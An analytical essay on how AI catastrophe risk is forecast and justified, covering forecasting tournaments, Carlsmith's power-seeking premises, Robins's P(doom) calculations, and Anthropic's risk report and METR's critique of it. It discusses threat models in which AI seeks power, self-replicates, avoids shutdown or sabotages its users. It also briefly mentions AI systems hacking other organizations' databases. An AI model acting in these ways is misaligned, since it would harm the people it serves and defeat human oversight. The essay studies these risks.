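Participants first made their forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then mixed the teams, and in the last stage each team reviewed the other teams' forecasts. Participants gave reasons as well as numbers at every stage, and wrote more than five million words.

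Participants could earn bonuses for the accuracy of their short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030. For the long-term questions, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. They also asked participants for their own beliefs, without a reward, and the published medians mostly come from those answers.

Teammates judged the rationales by voting on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners got cash prizes. In March 2022, Karger and colleagues had proposed a more formal version that tests how well forecasters predict how insightful other people will find an explanation. In both schemes the judges are other forecasters, so a bad argument can still win if most people find it convincing.

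The medians for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 moved as follows.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any discussion | 0.5% | 6% | 12 |
| At the end | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half in percentage points, but by only a third as a ratio. Karger puts little weight on even this much convergence, because news during those months may have affected the forecasts and many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. Dropout alone can move a median. If five experts say 1, 3, 6, 10 and 20%, their median is 6%. If the two with the highest estimates leave, the median falls to 3% even though nobody has changed their mind.

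(These numbers are easy to mix up. Later in the same interview, Karger recalls the AI medians as 6% and 1%, which are the tournament's medians for extinction from *any* cause.)

### What the reasons add to the medians

Few people will read five million words, so the public received a condensed version of the reasons. Each team wrote a joint rationale with the main arguments from its discussions. Researchers then condensed these rationales into lists of arguments for and against, with footnotes containing quotations labeled by team number. Karger warns that such summaries reflect the researchers' own understanding of the debate.

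Several teams argued that extinction would be very hard to bring about. One noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand people belong to tribes with no outside contact, so an AI would have to hunt down small groups that posed no threat to it. This argument gives reason to doubt extinction as the tournament defined it, but not to doubt that people could permanently lose control of their future. A reader who saw only the 0.38% estimate might be reassured about both.

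The medians show how much this argument could explain of the gap between the groups.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 18% | 25% | 1.4 |

The last row suggests that the groups mainly disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and nearly agreed on how often a catastrophe would lead to human extinction. This comparison is rough because it divides one median by another.

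Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive doesn't explain much of that gap either. Superforecasters expected it by 2060 and experts by 2046. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and six times afterwards.

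Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the effects of AI. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 to 3%. In the written discussions, less worried participants were more confident that people would solve alignment (giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) and refuse to deploy risky systems.

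Users of these estimates must choose which group of forecasters to rely on. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) treats the tournament as the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, but its results differ greatly depending on which group's forecasts go into the model. The written rationales at least let users base their choice on the forecasters' arguments rather than their job titles.

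### The first predictions to come due

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported on the 38 of 172 questions settled by then. Participants badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
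| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here, but this may not support their higher estimates of AI risk, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions. The experts did worse on green technology, for example. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple forecast of no change.

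Participants who were accurate on short-term questions held much the same views on existential risk as those who were not. Short-term accuracy therefore did not show whose long-term estimates to trust, though the organizers had hoped it would. More questions resolve in 2030.

The reasons given for a forecast can prove wrong long before anyone can score the forecast itself. One team's rationale included the view that AI research at the time was a dead end and that general intelligence would need something better than deep learning. The results of 2025 count against that view, though they don't refute it. Nobody can yet score a forecast of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, but a reader can ask how much of it depended on AI progress stalling.

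### Forty possible cruxes

One complaint about the tournament was that participants had spread their attention over too many subjects to engage properly with any. In April and May 2023, the Institute therefore had 22 people discuss only AI. Eleven were sceptics from the earlier tournament, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about AI and were recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

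At the start of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. Participants then spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 30. The Forecasting Research Institute's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, gives medians of 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group, apparently from the end of the project.

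Participants also worked through about 40 possible *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change someone's mind. For each one, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and what their probability of catastrophe would be after a "yes" or a "no".

One crux was whether METR, an independent group that tests AI models, would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance that METR would conclude this. If it did, their risk estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. For their present estimate to be coherent, they must expect it to fall to about 0.09% if METR doesn't reach that conclusion, since 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% is about 0.1%. The question was worth little to them because they considered a "yes" so unlikely.

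A crux can also be expected to bring two people closer together, provided they disagree about the answer. Here is an invented one.

| | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe, if yes | Catastrophe, if no | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 60% | 31% | 16% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Neither person expects their own estimate to change on average. But an outsider who puts the chance of "yes" at 40% expects the concerned person to end up with an estimate of 0.4 × 31% + 0.6 × 16%, or 22%, and the sceptic with 0.15%. The gap between them would shrink by about three percentage points, from 24.9 to 21.85.

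The best of the real cruxes closed only about one point of the gap of about 25 between the two groups. Concerned participants would change their estimates most if alignment researchers changed theirs, and sceptics would do so if superforecasters changed theirs. Each group gave less weight to the other's authorities. Among more substantive questions, the concerned group's most important cruxes were the METR test and a war between major powers, while the sceptics' was progress in technologies that could kill everyone.

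### Where the sceptics and the concerned parted

The other questions in the study narrow down the disagreement a good deal.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than people at 95% of economically relevant work, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 but is not widely deployed | 20% | 4% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.1% | 25% |
| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

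Subtracting the second row from the first leaves the sceptics with a chance of roughly 70%, and the concerned with 84%, that people will build powerful AI and deploy it widely this century. Medians don't subtract exactly, but the two results are close to each other. If catastrophe requires deployment, the sceptics' estimates imply a chance of catastrophe of about 0.14% (0.1/70) once deployment has happened, and those of the concerned imply about 30% (25/84). Nearly all of the 250-fold difference therefore comes from disagreement about what deployed AI would do before 2100, which nobody could have worked out from the 0.1% and 25% estimates alone.

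Karger takes the last row to mean that both groups think AI is dangerous and disagree mainly about when. That may be partly right, but the row also covers a broader event, which includes the loss of half the population together with a large drop in wellbeing. Some of the agreement could come from this broader definition rather than the longer period.

The written arguments pointed to a more general difference in outlook. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants reasoned from the arrival of humans, which was fast by the standards of other species and drove several of them extinct. Karger concludes that the two sides understood each other's arguments and still disagreed. The report describes the debate at length, so readers can judge this conclusion.

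The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly. It also tested cruxes one at a time, and several surprises in the same direction might change people's views far more than any single one. Karger knows of no good data on whether people can predict how they will change their minds.

### Which rationales go with accuracy

If some kinds of reasoning reliably accompany good forecasts, readers could look for them when they can't check forecasts against outcomes. In 2022, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues published a computer analysis of rationales from several geopolitical tournaments. The best forecasters more often weighed conflicting considerations and tried to reconcile them. They also used more *comparison classes*, meaning sets of similar past cases. Someone forecasting a coup might start from how often coups succeed in comparable countries. Training and teamwork,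 which make forecasters more accurate, also made their rationales look more like those of superforecasters.

This correlation doesn't show that writing such a rationale improves a forecast, which would take an experiment to establish. It is also hard to apply to AI, because sceptical and worried participants used different comparison classes. Sceptical participants cited earlier predictions of general AI that had failed, and worried ones cited 78 years of growth in data processing. Giving credit for using a comparison class would therefore not favour either side. The tournament's two groups did agree on natural causes of extinction such as asteroids, where a long record provides a good comparison class. Both gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction from these causes by 2100.

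### A standing panel on AI

The Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years in a panel known as LEAP. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of the panel's rationales. They also found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. For example, if one expert expects a milestone around 2035 and another around 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years, the variance within each forecast is 25, and so is the variance between their central dates. Reporting only the panel's median, 2040, would hide both kinds of uncertainty.

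In a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the risk of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median estimates under two assumptions about progress up to 2030.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
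| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Institute describes the difference in estimated risk as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold. Stating which scenario an estimate assumes avoids confusing the danger of AI with the speed of progress.

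The rationales also showed a confusion that was not visible in the numbers alone. Under rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those who gave a higher share argued that AI was becoming part of every route to catastrophe, while others treated the non-AI routes as substantial risks of their own. They may have disagreed partly about what counts as "caused by AI" rather than about what will happen.

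Forecasters can also draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panelists read Anthropic's voluntary decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that governments would soon act. Others argued that restraint by companies makes government action less necessary.

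Publishing the exact question helped outsiders catch a mistake in LEAP's first report. The survey had asked respondents to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios, at the end of 2030, as the best description of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. But a respondent who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of panelists to call it rapid. The Institute corrected the report and its announcement after readers objected, according to comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

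The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the panel repeated one of its original questions for the first time. The question concerned AI's effect on society by 2040. With rationales from both rounds, a reader could see whether new evidence explains a changed estimate. Directive 203 sets a similar standard for intelligence analysts.

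### Reasons written after the number

A forecaster may pick a number by instinct and then look for reasons to support it. Karger and colleagues suspect something like this happened in the 2022 tournament. Forecasts changed little over four months, which would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, where they would not have to face being wrong, but not about the next few years.

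A written rationale can also do almost nothing to narrow down the probability. The Institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. It then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, such as roughly one in 300,000 for dying by lightning, and the median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. They had presumably learned nothing about AI in between, and the rationale "this is very unlikely" would fit either answer. In a follow-up, several people chose the lowest probability on offer.

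To test whether a forecaster's estimate depends on a stated reason, it is better to ask how the estimate would change if the reason were false than to ask for a longer explanation. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 0.1% writes that AI is safe because current methods can't produce general intelligence. If they would stay at 0.1% after learning that current methods can, their estimate didn't depend on that reason. The crux study did roughly this, and its results suggest that many participants relied on trust in people like themselves, which they might not have mentioned in a rationale.

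### Who relied on what

The summaries list the arguments raised, but not how many people relied on each or what numbers they gave. For example, one team's text on catastrophe attributes the logistical argument to "some team members", which could mean two sceptics or half the team.

Two hypothetical panels illustrate why it matters which argument each forecaster relies on. Each panel has five members, who all put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, and both panels mention the arguments that AI needs another scientific breakthrough and that killing everyone is hard. In the first panel, all five members rely mainly on the missing breakthrough and would raise their estimates to 5% without that argument. In the second, only one member does. Summaries of the two panels' rationales could be identical, but news of a breakthrough would raise the median estimate to 5% in the first panel and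 leave it at 1% in the second.

Team numbers in the footnotes help a little by linking an argument to a group, but they don't link it to a person or an estimate. The crux study offers a better model. Its public package of data and code, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, lists each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias, so an outsider can recalculate which cruxes mattered and to whom. Publishing each rationale under an alias, next to its author's estimate, would let readers see which arguments the low estimates depend on without naming anyone.

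## AI catastrophe estimates published with their derivation

Tournament rationales usually give reasons for a number without showing how the reasons lead to it. A researcher at Open Philanthropy and a mathematics student have published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe with the full calculation, so a reader can replace any step and see how the total changes.

### Six premises and a product

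Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considers "APS" (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He derives the estimate from a series of premises, giving each a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true.

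| | Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
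| 5 | This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gives reasons for and against most premises. On the third, he expects perfect alignment to be very difficult, but thinks developers could make a lot of progress by selecting against visible power-seeking during training. On the fourth, he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings, but expects the less responsible developers to continue anyway. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars in damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humanity losing control of its future.

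Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't meet one of his premises, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He calls the total unstable. It ranges from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moves between 1 and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%, but he left the six probabilities unchanged, so readers can't see what changed his mind. If he had become certain of the first premise and kept the other five probabilities, the product would be only 7.9%, or just under 10% with the extra two points. Faster AI progress therefore can't explain the rise unless it also changed his view of the later premises or of routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover.

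### Other people's numbers for the same premises

Open Philanthropy invited outsiders to review a draft. Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, collected twelve of their reviews and tabulated each reviewer's probabilities. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment added answers from 21 superforecasters. Selected estimates follow, in per cent.

| | 1 Feasible | 2 Incentives | 3 Alignment hard | 4 Damage | 5 Disempowerment | 6 Catastrophe | Overall |
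|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
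| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The anonymous engineer and Wallace, a philosopher, both arrived at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but thought enormous damage was almost certain if the first three premises held. The engineer expected the systems to be feasible but trusted people to learn from early failures. If both became certain of the first premise and changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%.

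The superforecasters' 1% looks like a milder version of Carlsmith's 5%, but it isn't. On the first three premises they were more worried than he was, with a product of 42% against his 21%. On the last three, their product was about 0.5% and his was 25%. They thought it quite likely that the world would face tempting, misaligned systems, and very unlikely that people would fail to contain them. (Their six medians multiply to 0.2% rather than 1%, because medians don't multiply exactly.)

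Lifland's estimate is about 74 times Garfinkel's. Premise 3 accounts for a factor of 5, premise 5 for 2.7, premise 1 for 2.2, premise 4 for 1.8, and the other two together for 1.4. The products of the premise probabilities for the two most extreme reviewers, Kokotajlo and Thorstad, differ by a factor of about two million, and premises 3 and 5 alone account for a factor of about 140,000. Apart from Thorstad, every reviewer who gave a number for premise 2, which concerns incentives, put it at 50% or more.

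In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reviewer Nate Soares rejects the six-step format and uses three steps instead, reaching an estimate above 77%. He agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that figure much too low. He expects society to respond so incompetently that people could fail at alignment even if it isn't very hard.

### How Robins got to 2.76%

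*My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) starts from the "Doom Train", a list of 11 claims by the podcaster Liron Shapira. Anyone who doesn't expect AI to bring doom has to accept at least one of them. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) goes through the same list, but merges two of the claims and gives no number for the last, that worrying about AI doom is bad epistemology.

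| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms people at all significant mental tasks won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People will spot and stop a misaligned AI | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% |
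| People can align superintelligent AI | 20% | 20% |
| Once they have, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| An unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |

Robins's baseline of 30.63% is the sum of two parts. In the first, a hostile AI arrives, nobody aligns or stops it, and nobody is spared. With the 2025 numbers, the probability of this is 0.85 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.99, or about 18.5%. In the second, the AI turns out harmless or aligned but peace doesn't follow, which adds about 12%.

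About 40% of that baseline therefore depends on the 80% chance of peace, which he says came from "nothing but vibes". In 2025 he also described the 80% as the chance of a *utopian* future, so anything short of utopia counts as doom in the calculation. In a 2026 post he wrote that a merely decent future isn't doom, but he kept the 80%. If he meant the 2026 definition, the 80% should probably have been higher and the risk lower.

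Robins thought that 30.63% was missing some outside considerations, so he multiplied it by three "Bayes factors":

- 0.75, because earlier predictions of doom had failed
- 0.2, because superforecasters gave very low estimates
- 0.6, because AI developers and top officials seemed unworried

The result was 2.76%, inside the range of 1 to 5% that he had believed before he started.

### The discount that Robins withdrew

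Within a day, a reader called Jason commented that these factors limited the result to between 0 and 9%. They multiply to 0.09, so even someone certain of doom after going through the 11 claims would have ended up at 9%.

A real Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It multiplies the odds instead of the probability, so it can't impose such a ceiling. Applying the same three factors to the odds would have turned 30.63% into 3.8%, so this error was fairly small. Whether the factors' values were justified was a bigger question.

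In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a debate with Robins, Shapira argued that humanity's survival so far has a Bayes factor of 1, because people in the years before 2027 would see the same record of survival whether or not humanity was going to die out that year. The failure of past doomsayers might still be evidence about the reliability of doomsayers, but Robins later decided that religious prophets were a poor guide to the reliability of AI researchers. Robins conceded that his reasoning hadn't been properly Bayesian. He had already raised his estimate to 3.38% because a paper from Anthropic had made him less hopeful that AI would be aligned by default. During the debate he weakened all three factors and raised it to 8%.

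Robins cited the sceptics' 0.12% from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study as the superforecasters' view. Jeroen Willems, a reader, pointed out that this group was chosen for its scepticism, so its estimate couldn't show what superforecasters in general believe.

In August 2026, Robins called the approach completely wrong. He dropped the first and third factors and replaced the second with a weighted average. His own calculation now gave 42.22%, and the median superforecaster in a recent survey estimated a 0.88% chance of a catastrophe by 2050. Giving the superforecasters 60% of the weight results in 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22%, or 17.42%.

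Because he published every step, anyone can combine the old numbers with the new method and the other way round.

| His probability from the claims | Old factors | New average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025: 30.63% | 2.76% | 12.8% |
| 23 June 2025: 37.5% | 3.38% | 15.5% |
| August 2026: 42.22% | 3.80% | 17.42% |

Robins's changed views about the claims raise the estimate by a factor of about 1.4, and his new method raises it by about 4.6. The two effects overlap somewhat, because he dropped the discount for unworried insiders partly in response to insiders starting to worry. He mentions a statement on pacing AI progress signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. Most of the increase still came from correcting a mistake, but someone who saw only 2.76% and 17.42% would naturally think that a year of news had made Robins six times as worried.

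Robins acknowledges that the new method's 60% weight is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged logarithmically. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives 4.9%. The choice of averaging method changes the estimate more than everything he learned about the 11 claims in a year. The two numbers being averaged also refer to different events, since the superforecasters were estimating the probability that at least a tenth of humanity would die.

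### Whether multiplying steps lowers the answer

In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger argued that the multi-step method explained why Carlsmith's figure was so low. Critics call this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. It can happen when people hesitate to call any step nearly certain, since someone who never goes above 90% can't give a ten-step argument more than 35%. It can also happen when people forget to update on the earlier steps. For example, someone might give a 50% chance that alignment is hard and a 30% chance that disaster follows, for a product of 15%. If the 30% is their estimate for today's world, and they would give 60% after learning that alignment is hard, the product should have been 30%.

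Carlsmith accepts that both can happen, but he replies in the same discussion that leaving a claim whole is also risky because it can hide how many separate things have to be true. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20%, which comes to 4.6%. That is close to 5.1%, but he admits that he was already used to thinking in six steps, so it isn't much of a test.

Kokotajlo's review suggests that the effect can be large. His six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He had raised the multiple-stage worry himself. Some of the gap could also come from routes to catastrophe that don't require every premise, which the product excludes by design.

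Soares would rather list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive, which reverses the bias. If survival takes six steps and each has a 90% chance of going right, the chance of survival is 53% and the chance of catastrophe is 47%. Carlsmith did write a version in positive terms, but it tests only the effect of the wording. It doesn't address Soares's objection because it just negates the premises, so humanity is still safe if any one of the original premises fails.

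Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong result when safeguards depend on one another. *What are the odds?* (2025) warns that a model in which several layers of protection must all fail may assume four layers when there are really only two. If each layer has a 30% chance of failing, four independent layers all fail 0.8% of the time, while two both fail 9% of the time. Shapira says much the same about the Doom Train, whose stops he never meant as independent events.

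### Premises about words and values

Some premises can't be settled by evidence about AI alone. *Are we locked into p doom* describes a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, in which participants tried to build a tree of the assumptions behind AI doom. They got stuck on questions such as whether an AI that is merely indifferent to people counts as misaligned. The essay concludes that a probability assigned to a definitional claim is only an intuition expressed as a number.

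Carlsmith's sixth premise is partly of this kind. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, because the AI systems that took over might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones. He and Carlsmith could agree on every fact about such a future and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. Wording also matters for the first premise. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then.

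Carlsmith concedes that his premises are too loose for a prediction market, but adds that very precise ones might exclude scenarios that matter. Keeping the value judgment in a separate step seems like a good compromise. A reader who shares Aschenbrenner's view can replace 95% with 50% and get 2.7%, without changing the estimates for the other five premises. The essay's own alternative is also loose. It defines doom as AI making dangerous conditions worse faster than society can correct them, and people could argue for a long time about whether recommendation algorithms already do that.

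### Steps without evidence

A derivation can also look more solid than it is. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of an 80% forecast that aliens will land within ten years, which nobody would take seriously without seeing the evidence. Each probability multiplied in a derivation needs evidence too. By the standard of the plumber's boiler records, readers can trace most of Carlsmith's steps but check few of them. His 65% for the first premise comes from a forecast of AI progress that he leaves out of the report, and he says he hadn't thought very much about the 95% for the last. He discusses the third premise at length but doesn't show why its probability should be 40% rather than 25% or 60%.

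Stating premises separately does make it easier for others to look for the missing evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches the premises to narrower claims, such as the claim that capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals, and examines the evidence for some of those claims.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the reasoning behind the third and fourth premises. The fact that power would help an AI achieve almost any goal doesn't imply that the AI would pursue power by any means. Thorstad, for example, could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he cares about other things too. The argument for catastrophe needs AI systems that care so little about people that they would permanently disempower humanity to gain power. He grants that training can instil the wrong goal, as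 when an agent learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, but says that many such examples involve very simple systems. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That refusal shows that the model can state the moral objection, but not that it would act on it. Robins points to AI systems that have since done things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other organizations' databases. The paper also doesn't explain the 0.1% that Thorstad gave the third premise in his review. The failure of existing arguments to establish a claim is a good reason not to be confident in it, but giving it a probability of one in a thousand requires strong evidence that it is false.

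## Risk reports by AI developers and international panels

Carlsmith and Robins could publish every step of their estimates because each reported one person's opinion. Institutions have to agree on wording, and some rely on evidence they want to keep secret. International panels summarize research on AI risk for governments. Developers rate the dangers of their own systems in words such as "very low". A few researchers build models in which experts estimate each step of a possible attack.

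### Two international panels

The nations at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a regular review of the science. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. IPCC authors have less freedom because governments must approve their summaries.

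According to Computer Weekly's summary of the report, some experts expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others argue that widespread AI adoption would greatly reduce employment and wages. It is too soon for a definitive assessment, but early evidence suggests that junior positions in fields like writing and translation are most at risk.

Moss and Schneider, who wrote the IPCC's first guidance on uncertainty, would probably have liked that this wording keeps the two camps apart instead of averaging them. But "some" and "others" could describe a split of 15 to 1 or 8 to 8. An IPCC author might have written "AI will reduce total employment (limited evidence, low agreement)" and "junior writers and translators are most at risk (limited evidence, medium agreement)". These ratings are invented, but ratings like them would let readers see that the second claim is less disputed than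 the first.

The UN has its own panel, with scientists from every region. The panel's first publication was the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). In the announcement, the United Nations (2026) highlighted a warning that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Nobody could score the warning in that form, because it doesn't specify a safeguard, a measure or a period. The panel could be more specific in its first comprehensive report, which is due in 2027.

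### What "very low" rested on

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under a new version of the company's safety policy, rated four dangers. Anthropic plans to publish a new report every three to six months.

| Danger | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotage the organizations that use them | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research in key fields, causing dangerously fast change | Very low |
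| Small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make novel ones | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The summary gives no probability range or time period for any rating, so one reader might interpret "very low" as a 1% chance and another as a one-in-a-million chance. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems.

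Anthropic distinguishes between the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. This distinction is useful because, if five companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that it adds little to the danger, since the other four would still be selling theirs.

For automated research, Anthropic listed the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time.

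| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| 45 hard problems from a software engineering test | 21.24 solved on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most |
| Second internal set | 0.613, above the 0.6 limit for ruling out the level of an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the survey's threshold |
| Pace of improvement | Fairly steady over about a year (low confidence) |

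Readers can trace the "very low" rating to these five items and see that both internal sets of tasks no longer provided much reassurance, because the model had nearly reached the maximum score on one and passed the limit on the other. Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to show with concrete tests that the model was far from automating the company's research. The rating therefore depended heavily on the survey.

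The survey asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that Opus 4.6 could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. All 16 respondents could have answered no while thinking this 40% likely. The sample was also small. Even if 17% of the technical staff would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would have had a 5% chance of including none of them.

Readers can find gaps in the evidence on weapons in the same way. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to Claude scored 63% on average, give or take 13 points, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio between the scores is about 2.5, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stronger safeguards. But at the top of the range, 76%, the ratio would be about three, which is above the threshold. Anthropic also states that it ran the trial on the older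 Opus 4 and did not repeat it for Opus 4.6. Neither gap affects Opus 4.6's safeguards, since Anthropic already applies the stronger ones, but both matter to anyone using the trial to judge the remaining risk.

Anthropic concedes that it is hard to infer the risk of a real attack from such results. It doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and the tests can only use stand-ins for the dangerous work. So the record contains the evidence and the rating, but little explanation of how the evidence supports the rating.

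### A conclusion METR accepted on other grounds

METR, an independent group that tests AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In March, METR (2026) found that a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 generally represented its evidence clearly. METR's review of the February section on automated research was much more critical. That review came out on 8 May, according to METR's *Updates*, so readers had only Anthropic's own account for about three months.

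METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its "very low" risk estimate. It objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic's argument was mainly about fully automating research, and METR's broader objection was that AI could speed up research considerably, and so contribute to the danger, long before that point.

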